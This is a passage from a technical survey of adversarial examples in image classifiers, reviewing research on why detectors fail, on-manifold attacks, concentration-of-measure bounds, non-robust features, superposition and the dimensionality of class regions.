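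Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them. Against attacks that were, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the images that got past each detector were visually indistinguishable from the originals.

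One detector relied on adversarial digits having more weight on the last principal components than natural digits do. This held on MNIST, but only because the pixels around the edge of a natural digit are almost always exactly black, and attacks tend to lighten them slightly. Those pixels vary so little that the last 74 components account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. On CIFAR-10 there was no detectable difference. Another detector compared whole sets of images with a general statistical test, which failed to distinguish 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images from natural ones. That is weak evidence that the two distributions are close, because a general test in thousands of dimensions can easily miss a small shift.

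On MNIST, the average $L_2$ perturbation needed to fool the classifier rose from 2.05 to 3.81 when the attack also had to get past the kernel density detector. People begin to notice the changes at the larger size. So requiring a high estimated density made adversarial digits rarer near each image but did not eliminate them.

PixelDefend purifies an image before the classifier labels it. It replaces each value in turn with the one to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability, within 16 brightness steps of the input. When attacks targeted only the classifier and changed each value by at most eight steps, PixelDefend raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's lowest accuracy under these attacks from 0% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 92% to 85%. Song and colleagues also attacked the purifier and classifier together. The gradients vanished, and ten hours of computing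 produced 100 images, none of which fooled the system. The researchers took this as one reason to believe that such examples are hard to find.

PixelDefend's apparent robustness came from gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports an adaptive attack that cut the defense's accuracy from 46% to 9% with nearly the same perturbation budget. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust than adversarial training alone.

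The LID detector had also passed its designers' own test, in which an adaptive attack failed on at least 95.7% of images. But that attack may have been weak, because the set of nearest neighbours changes abruptly as an image moves, which makes the gradients unreliable. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by generating their attacks with one batch of natural images and testing them against another. On captioned photographs, the nearest-neighbour AUC fell from above 95% for most attacks to between 50% and 75%, while the AUC for LID ranged from 32% to 95%. They describe the method as robust, which is hard to accept for the nearest-neighbour score. In several cases LID detected the adaptive attack more easily than the original one, for example 90% against 74% for one attack on ALBEF. Those tests used different batch sizes, but an attacker would not choose a version that is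 easier to detect, so the LID figures probably overstate its robustness.

### Why a defence based on density can fail

When such a defence fails, the density estimate may have been poor. The attacker then exploits the estimate's mistakes, and the successful images may still be far from the data. Kindermans and Staats take this view, arguing that the idea behind defences like PixelDefend is sound but that an accurate data manifold is very hard to learn in practice. Their curves support them. A perfect detector for that task would reject everything off the manifold, and the best on-manifold attack they found would still leave the classifier with 94.8% accuracy.

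The other possibility is that adversarial examples also exist where natural data are common, so even a perfect density estimate would not stop them. One of Carlini and Wagner's experiments offers some support for this. They projected MNIST digits onto their main principal components, sometimes as few as 25, before passing them to a convolutional network. This discards any perturbation in the remaining directions, yet the network was no more robust than one without the projection. The evidence is suggestive at best, because real digits fill only a small part of even a 25-dimensional space, and the successful perturbations may have moved images into the empty part.

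PixelDefend's step-by-step search does not find the most probable image within the allowed distance of the input, and purified images were still less likely than natural ones. The 9% accuracy could therefore come from PixelCNN's errors, from the search, or from classifier errors on images that really are probable. Checking the purified images with an independent density model would help separate these explanations.

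A detector can fail even when an attack lowers every image's density, because natural photographs vary so much in density that a single threshold may not separate attacked images from unusual natural ones.

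## Adversarial examples that stay within the data

Adversarial examples can lie where the data are common, not only in low-density regions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found many such examples in artificial data whose density they knew exactly.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The data come from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Half the points lie on each sphere, spread evenly, and the task is to tell which sphere a point belongs to. All points on a sphere have the same density, so a misclassified point on it cannot be in a low-density region.

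Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD with a different projection, which rescaled the point to its original length after each step. This kept the point on its own sphere and preserved its true class, which depends only on length. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors are very rare because they fill a tiny part of the sphere, not because the density there is low.

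It is easier to see how this happens in a simpler network, which rotates the input to new coordinates $z$ and assigns it to the outer sphere if

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \alpha_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \alpha_{500} z_{500}^2 > 1.$$

The network classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients lie between $1/1.3^2 = 0.59$ and 1. A random point's length is spread over all the coordinates, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, and mistakes in individual coefficients cancel out. But an attacker can turn the point towards an axis whose coefficient is above 1. After training on a million points, this network also made no mistakes on 20 million random ones, although well over half of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. With 50 million training points, every coefficient was within the range and no adversarial examples remained.

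Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier for these data. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, with $\mu$ at most one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$d = -\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. This is Ford and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary, with $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the standard deviation of one coordinate of a random point on the sphere. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows 0.23. Doubling the distance from 0.10 would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Networks of three very different designs all came close to the limit, so on this task a network can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

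On MNIST, unlike on the spheres, an ordinary network could in principle become much more robust without becoming more accurate. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the set is 6.6. For a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. Digits vary far more in some directions than in others, whereas a sphere is the same in every direction. The spheres also have a codimension of 1, compared with more than 700 for MNIST.

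Gal and Smith accept that the spheres dataset has adversarial examples in high-density regions, but attribute them to the network's design. Rotating a point never changes its class, so a classifier with this invariance built in would need only one training point from each sphere to classify both correctly. They argue that an ideal model that captures all such invariances could have adversarial examples only where the density is low, though real image classifiers fall well short of that ideal.

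### Concentration of measure

The limit for the spheres follows from concentration of measure, which means that in some high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the volume lies close to any region that is not too small. For a sphere of radius 1, the northern hemisphere plus everything within 0.1 of it makes up 55% of the surface in three dimensions and more than 99.5% in 1,000 dimensions.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, applied this to images, which they treat as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Take any classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to a given class, and pick a random image from that class. With probability at least

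$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

either the classifier gets the image wrong or there is an image with a different label within an $L_2$ distance of $\varepsilon$. (The formula corrects a misprint in the published exponent.) $U$ is the highest density the class reaches, relative to an even spread over the cube. If the class were spread evenly, $U$ would be 1, and a perturbation of length 1 would be enough for 99% of its images, however many pixels they had.

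But an evenly spread class would consist of static. A perturbation that uses the full budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has length 1.74, and at that length the bound is above zero only if $U$ is below about 150,000. Real classes are far more localised. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimate that a typical class of seed photographs, at 32 × 32 pixels, fits into less than $10^{-1000}$ of the cube, which makes the bound meaningless. Their attacks still got easier as resolution rose.

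Shafahi and colleagues doubt that dimension is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They proved that copying each MNIST pixel into a block leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged, provided the perturbation is scaled up to match the larger image. Ordinary networks did become more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, but they attributed this to weak training. They also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly the same number of input values (3,072, against 3,136 for the digits). The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, which they attributed to the photographs' greater complexity.

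*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a tiny volume. A robust classifier must keep each image at least $\varepsilon$ inside the region for its class, and in high dimensions very little of a region is that far inside. Shrinking the radius of a 1,000-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.9 leaves about $10^{-46}$ of its volume. If the classes are concentrated in this way and also well separated, a robust classifier does exist, because it can assign each class the region its data occupy plus a margin of $\varepsilon$. The proof does not give a general method for learning that classifier from examples.

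Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoided the empty parts of the cube by assuming that a smooth generator produces the data from a latent vector of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers. If no class has more than half the probability, for at least 83% of images a change of length 2 in the latent vector is enough to change the label, whatever the classifier. A typical latent vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, or 10 if $d$ is 100. The altered image is still a possible output of the generator, so it stays on the manifold.

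The theorem, however, covers every change of label, including correct ones such as a perfect classifier's switch between cats and dogs. It therefore limits how far images can be from a decision boundary, but it does not prove that there are errors on the manifold, which has to be shown by attacking a trained network.

### Attacking through a generative model

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, attacked small convolutional networks on four image collections. For one of them, FONTS, they made the images themselves by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, so they knew the manifold exactly. The others were EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (photographs of faces). For these they approximated the manifold with VAE-GANs, autoencoders trained together with a second network that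 tries to tell their images from real ones. The attack searches for

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big)$$

where $z$ is the short latent vector to which the encoder compresses the original image, and the decoder, dec, turns $z + \zeta$ back into an image. This is PGD on the latent vector instead of the pixels, with gradients that pass through the decoder as well as the classifier. It runs for up to 40 steps and stops if the label changes.

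Each class had its own encoder and decoder, so that a decoder trained on 8s would draw only 8s. The attack found errors on all four datasets, though it succeeded much less often than ordinary PGD. It made meaningful changes, such as removing a pullover's collar, while ordinary PGD's changes looked like noise.

Stutz and colleagues also measured how far ordinary adversarial examples lay from the manifold. On FONTS, they searched for the transformation of the same letter that came closest to each attacked image. The closest was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about the length of the perturbation, which means the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold with the flat space through the original image and 50 of its neighbours, and got the same result.

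This is strong evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, especially on FONTS, but it does not show that they are biased toward perpendicular directions. The FONTS transformations have only six parameters and the images have 784 pixels, so a random perturbation would also have more than 99% of its length off the manifold.

In the supplement to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele give a reason to expect the loss gradient to point off the data manifold more than a random direction would. A well-trained network has a loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold, so the loss hardly changes along it, and the gradient must point away from it. Real networks fit this argument only roughly. Bordt and colleagues found that gradients had a larger share along the manifold than random directions would.

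Their most informative experiment varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, both test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST and less closely on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned manifold was less accurate. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. In fully connected networks it stayed near 100% regardless of test error, except in those given ordinary adversarial training.

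Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply generalisation errors, which a large enough test set would contain. In line with this, training on them reduced test error, especially when there were few training images. Ordinary adversarial examples seem to need a different remedy. On the spheres, fewer errors did mean more robustness, but the attack there was searching for on-manifold errors.

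### Training against one kind of attack

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, ran PGD both on the pixels and on the latent vector of a generative model. These are the accuracies that remained:

| Images | Training | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Against pixel attacks | 95.51% | 15.53% |
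| MNIST | Against latent attacks | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against pixel attacks | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against latent attacks | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Against pixel attacks | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet | Against latent attacks | 0.03% | 27.53% |

On-manifold attacks were the stronger kind against ordinary networks only on CIFAR-10, though Xiao and colleagues make the claim more broadly. The perturbation budgets also aren't comparable, because a small change to a latent vector can change many pixels by a large amount. The more reliable finding is that training against one kind of attack gave little protection from the other. On MNIST, a network trained against both kept about 96% accuracy under each.

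They also ran an eigenspace attack, which has the same $L_2$ budget as an ordinary attack but is restricted to some of the principal components. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network kept 12% accuracy when the attack used the 500 components with the most variation, 22% when it used the 500 with the least, and about 5% when it used all 3,072. So directions in which photographs vary a lot are useful to an attacker. But the CIFAR-10 manifold is curved and has an estimated dimension of at most 26, so a straight step within a flat 500-dimensional space probably leaves it.

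### Approximate manifolds and changed classes

Outside artificial data, "on-manifold" means that a generative model can produce the image. Some of the letters generated by the VAE-GAN were misshapen, and most of the on-manifold faces weren't very realistic, so a network's mistake on such an image might be an off-manifold error.

Recent attacks often put less weight on staying strictly on the manifold. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats a generator's limited number of latent dimensions as a handicap, and doubles the number available by adding the difference between two generated images to the original image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of a diffusion model's autoencoder, mainly because the resulting smooth perturbations transfer well between networks.

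An attack along the manifold may also change the correct label. Stutz and colleagues require the original class to remain the most probable one under the true data distribution, but nobody can compute that for photographs. Class-specific decoders help only as far as they have learned the class correctly. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards the border between two classes. The images pick up more features of the wrong class as they approach it, and at some point a person might reasonably agree with the network's classification.

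Neither problem affects the spheres or FONTS, and a program recomputed the correct label for Kindermans and Staats's drawings of curves. So adversarial examples don't have to lie where the data has low density. For photographs, errors probably exist within the data too, since every network misclassifies some natural test images, but it is much less certain how close these errors are to a typical photograph.

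### Why ordinary attacks still leave the data

Fawzi and colleagues measured how far an image had to move before its label changed, with and without the requirement that it remain a possible output of the generator. They started from images made by a generator with 100 latent numbers. The distances below, as percentages of the average image's length, are those within which a quarter of the images changed label:

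| Images | Network | Within the generator's output | Unrestricted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | LeNet | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4.2 |

A random gradient would give a ratio of about $\sqrt{3072/100} = 5.5$. The two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had ratios well above that, so they were especially fragile off the manifold. The SVHN ResNet-101 had a ratio below 5.5, but the shortest path across its decision boundary still led off the manifold.

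An exact model of the data would remove most of this gap. A classifier could replace each input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then label that image. If moving a generated image a distance $r$ changes its label, the replacement is at most $r$ from the altered image and so at most $2r$ from the original. The unrestricted distance is therefore at least half the on-manifold distance. For the VGG network, this would raise the unrestricted distance about tenfold, from 0.023% to at least 0.24%.

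Gal and Smith tested ordinary gradient attacks on images whose density they knew. They generated images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 from a distribution over two latent variables, then attacked a standard network. On average, the density of the images fell as the attack proceeded. Together with the distances on FONTS, this supports the claim that gradient attacks free to change any pixel tend to leave the data, because the nearest errors are usually outside it, even though others lie within it. This claim is weaker than the one the spheres refute.

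## Other explanations: predictive features, superposition and oversized class regions

Separately trained networks often make the same mistakes on adversarial images. Leaving the data distribution might explain why a network makes mistakes, but not why different networks make the same ones. An image far from any training data could get any label, and two networks with different random starting weights have no obvious reason to choose the same one. When the linear classifier and the maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues compared both misread an attacked image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Picking at random among the nine wrong digits would give 11%, but a fair baseline is somewhat higher because some digits are easier to confuse than others.

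Goodfellow and colleagues also tested an ordinary maxout network and an adversarially trained one on adversarial examples made for the other. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the examples it was given. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6%, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when the examples were made using its own gradient. Examples made using a network's own gradient should be at least as effective as transferred ones, so the adversarially trained network's gradient was probably masked to some extent.

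Transfer is a useful test of three other explanations, which attribute adversarial examples to predictive features, crowded internal representations and class regions that are far too large.

### Faint patterns that predict the class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks change patterns that really do predict the class in natural images. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives an attack:

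$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards features only for helping to predict the label, so a network also learns predictive features that are not robust. An attacker can reverse these features with a perturbation that people don't notice.

Their main experiment trains a network on images whose labels look wrong:

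1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Use PGD, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, to push every training image towards some target class.
3. Label each altered image with its target class.
4. Train a new network on the altered images alone, then test it on natural images with their correct labels.

The target class was random in one version and always the next class on the list in the other, so every dog image in the second version was labeled "frog". Ilyas and colleagues also ran both versions on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad kinds of animal.

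| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, grouped ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. A network that learned from the visible animals would classify dogs as frogs and get almost every test image wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and assigned only 16.2% to the next class on the list. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, these figures became 5.8% and 65.5%. Those perturbations evidently carried little information about the target class, and the new network learned from what people can see.

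Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They altered an unrelated photograph until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to a chosen training image, then gave the photograph that image's label. Ordinary training on these altered photographs produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on natural test images and 48.2% under attack with an $L_2$ budget of 0.25. A network trained in the same way on the original images had 4.5% accuracy under that attack. The vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as on the network and the training method.

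Suppose that $u$ averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the tilted-boundary example, but that the faint feature $v$ is now informative too. It averages $+0.002$ in the first class and $-0.002$ in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so its sign alone gives the right class 97.7% of the time. Lowering $v$ by 0.004 moves it from the first class's average to the second's. The altered example is still unusual because $u$ and $v$ now point to different classes, and the density there is about 3,000 times lower than at the original. But however much training data there is nearby, a classifier that relies on $v$ makes a mistake because $v$ is good evidence for the other class.

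The predictive-features explanation is therefore compatible with the claim that attacks move inputs off the data distribution, but it competes with the claim that this shift causes the network's errors.

Faint predictive patterns also offer a direct explanation of transfer, since networks that learn from the same kind of data are likely to pick up the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the true classes best from these images were also the ones that, after ordinary training, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This result matches a specific prediction of the explanation, although five architectures is a small sample.

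### Leaks, bugs and dimples

A network might get some of its accuracy in the random-label experiment from robust features. If an attack makes a dog look slightly more like a cat, the network can benefit from learning that resemblance, because the original labels don't help predict the new ones. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten provably robust linear features. A linear classifier using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on natural test images after training on the random-label set, compared with 10% for guessing. On the next-class set it reached 6.8%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the next-class result is better supported, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed that version partly to rule out such leakage.

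Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful features. The attack minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

where $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ the target class and $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ are ten other networks trained on the same task. The perturbation has to fool $f$ while the other ten keep giving the correct answer. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of eight brightness steps:

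| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Produces the same wrong class in a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on attacked images: accuracy on true classes | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on attacked images: agreement with next-class labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A new network learned nothing about the true classes from the perturbations that did not transfer. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as further evidence that transfer comes from shared features, and said they had never meant to claim that *all* adversarial examples arise from features. But the PGD column weakens one of their replies, that their own next-class network learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects. In Nakkiran's version with this larger budget, the visible objects had more influence.

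Nakkiran describes the PGD gradient as having a feature component along the data manifold and a random component off it, and designed the new attack to keep only the random one. This description is illustrative, since the experiment did not measure where the images lay. It fits the theory of leftover initial weights well, because those weights are random and differ between networks, so an attack that relied on them alone should fool only the network it was built for.

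Nakkiran also built a dataset whose classes differ only in a robust way. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. On a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $+1$, a linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 that had fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images, wrong labels included, changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Tanay and Griffin had demonstrated this kind of overfitting with a support vector machine, and it does not depend on faint, useful patterns.

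*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* interprets the wrong-label experiment geometrically, using cats and guacamoles as the two classes. The first network labels everything above its boundary "cat", and the boundary passes just below each cat and just above each guacamole. An attack pushes the cats down through the boundary and the guacamoles up. The second network trains on the lowered cats, labelled "guacamole", and the raised guacamoles, labelled "cat". If its boundary settles along this warped sheet of images and then bends slightly to fit the labels, it ends up between the altered images and the originals, below the natural cats and above the natural guacamoles, much like the first network's boundary.

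The argument depends on the boundary settling along the warped sheet first. A flat boundary at the sheet's original height would also fit every altered image, with a larger margin, but it would leave natural images tied between the classes. Nakkiran's attack is another difficulty, because its images also cross the first network's boundary, yet training on them does not teach a second network the true classes. Shamir and colleagues consider the two explanations complementary and identify non-robust features with the directions off the manifold. That can't be exactly right, since a feature that predicts the class of natural images has to vary among them. Directions in which natural images vary slightly would fit both explanations. Shamir and colleagues leave transfer as their main open problem and hope that the shape of the image manifold, which is the same for every network, will help to solve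 it.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates the two kinds of example, using "adversarial bugs" only for those that exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the faint patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them.

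### More features than dimensions

A network may need to represent many more features than a layer has dimensions. Superposition is the name for doing this by giving the features directions that overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length 1, the layer's activity is $h = \sum_i a_i w_i$, and reading off feature $j$ gives

$$w_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

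The sum on the right is interference from other features. It stays small on natural inputs if only a few features are active at a time. An attacker can change all the features slightly, choosing each sign so that the contributions add up. With 100 random directions in 20 dimensions, a typical overlap is 0.22, and spreading a perturbation of fixed $L_2$ norm over all 100 features shifts the reading of feature $j$ about 2.4 times as far as applying it to feature $j$ alone. FGSM combines many small changes in the same way, but it changes pixels instead of features.

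*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension in a small artificial network, but was hesitant about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the idea further. Their network squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

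$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b) \ \text{ with } W^\top h \text{ in place of } W^\top x.$$

 The correction is needed because the published formula applies $W^\top$ to the input, although the reconstruction has to start from the 20 hidden units.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks and varied how often each feature was active. Networks packed more features into each dimension when the features were rarer. The attack added a little noise, then took one gradient step, 10% as long as the average input, to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

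Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure of superposition for ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activity by combining a few features from a large learned dictionary, which should be harder if there is more superposition. For the same number of active features, the reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks than for an ordinary one. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. However, robust networks may keep less detail about each image, which would make their activity easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

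PGD also raised the number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through interference. FGSM raised it only to 128 but also causes many errors on ImageNet, so a large increase does not seem necessary for a mistake.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied an artificial classifier instead. Each input value is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total, so they could recompute the right answer after every attack. The network is linear and compresses the input to $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$, then scores class $c$ with a vector $w_c$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead of class $t$ over class $s$ by

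$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\,\delta,$$

which is greatest, for a given $L_2$ length, when $\delta$ points along $W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$. When the class vectors overlap, this direction also changes the evidence for unrelated classes.

PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. A more informative experiment removed superposition by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. Each class then had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

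The same task gave the clearest result on transfer. Features that are often active together tend to take up directions that interfere little, so correlations in the data limit how a network can arrange them. Stevinson and colleagues varied these correlations and tested attacks on networks with different random starting weights:

| Correlations in the training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
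| None | 5% |
| Features paired up | 33% |
| All features linked in a ring | 98% |

Rotating the whole hidden layer leaves every overlap unchanged, so two networks can have completely different weights and still share their weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues also attribute transfer to structure in the data, but the two explanations differ over what makes a feature fragile. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

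Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. They compared how an attack changed the scores of uninvolved classes with the changes predicted from the overlap between classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten, and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have at least ten. Strong weight decay ($L_2$ regularisation) raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer, by confining the network's activity to about six dimensions. Overlap between classes in the last layer therefore explains little about the vulnerability of a typical CIFAR-10 network, although features in earlier layers could still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is *sufficient* for adversarial vulnerability.

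Where superposition applies, it completes the low-density account by explaining why models make errors in low-density regions. Interference between features is harmless on natural inputs because they activate few features at once. An attack works by activating combinations that natural data almost never produce, and as Stevinson and colleagues point out, such perturbations will generally lead off the data manifold.

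### Class regions that fill the input space

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs that a network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence, however little those inputs resemble it. To sample this set, they start from random pixels and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability until that probability passes 90%.

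Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th principal component. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line and 3,072 if the samples vary equally in all 3,072 directions. For CIFAR-10 they found:

| Images | Accuracy of the network under attack | Participation ratio |
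|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | – | about 10 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | 0% | about 3,060 |
| Samples from a moderately robust network | 43.2% | 1,397–3,016, depending on the class |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 71% | about 250 on average |

A second method, based on distances to the two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 dimensions for natural images and at least 500 for the ordinary network. Nearly all the samples looked like static. Recognisable animals appeared only in the lowest-dimensional classes of the more robust networks, such as one network's deer class, which had a participation ratio of 80.

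The pattern was similar on larger images. For CLIP, the figure was over 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. The region included only images with a similarity score of at least 0.6, which would exclude most natural photographs, since they typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that such large regions cause adversarial examples, since a region that extends in almost every direction must pass close to almost every image. They illustrate this with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point of a $D$-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

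$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. The $D-d$ directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid contribute all of this to the squared distance, which gives the first term. Within the ellipsoid's own directions, the points are about $\sqrt{d/6}$ apart, and only the part beyond the radius counts. For $D = 3{,}072$, the first term falls from 509 when $d$ is 20 to 2 when $d$ is 3,060.

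In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is some 40 times the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation on CIFAR-10. The ellipsoid therefore reproduces the trend but doesn't explain why adversarial perturbations are so small, which is the main question.

### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

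Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, those with higher accuracy under attack tended to have a lower participation ratio and a greater distance from random pixels to the class region. Both trends also appeared on ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues had predicted these correlations, and they stress that nobody had trained the networks to have low-dimensional regions.

That last fact also limits what the correlation can show. Adversarial training could make a network robust and shrink its class regions without one effect causing the other. The moderately robust network fits the causal claim poorly. It withstood attacks on 43% of all test images, yet its region for frogs had a participation ratio of 3,016, hardly less than an ordinary network's. A stronger test would be to lower the dimension without adversarial training and measure whether robustness increases.

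The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. The search starts from random pixels, which vary equally in every direction, so the participation ratio is initially close to 3,072. In a fragile network, a tiny step reaches 90% confidence, and the samples remain almost pure noise. In a robust network, the search has to move further, so following the gradient can give the samples more of a common pattern. A short distance would then cause a high measured dimension, the reverse of the proposed explanation. The result would still show that ordinary networks have confident regions close to nearly every random image.

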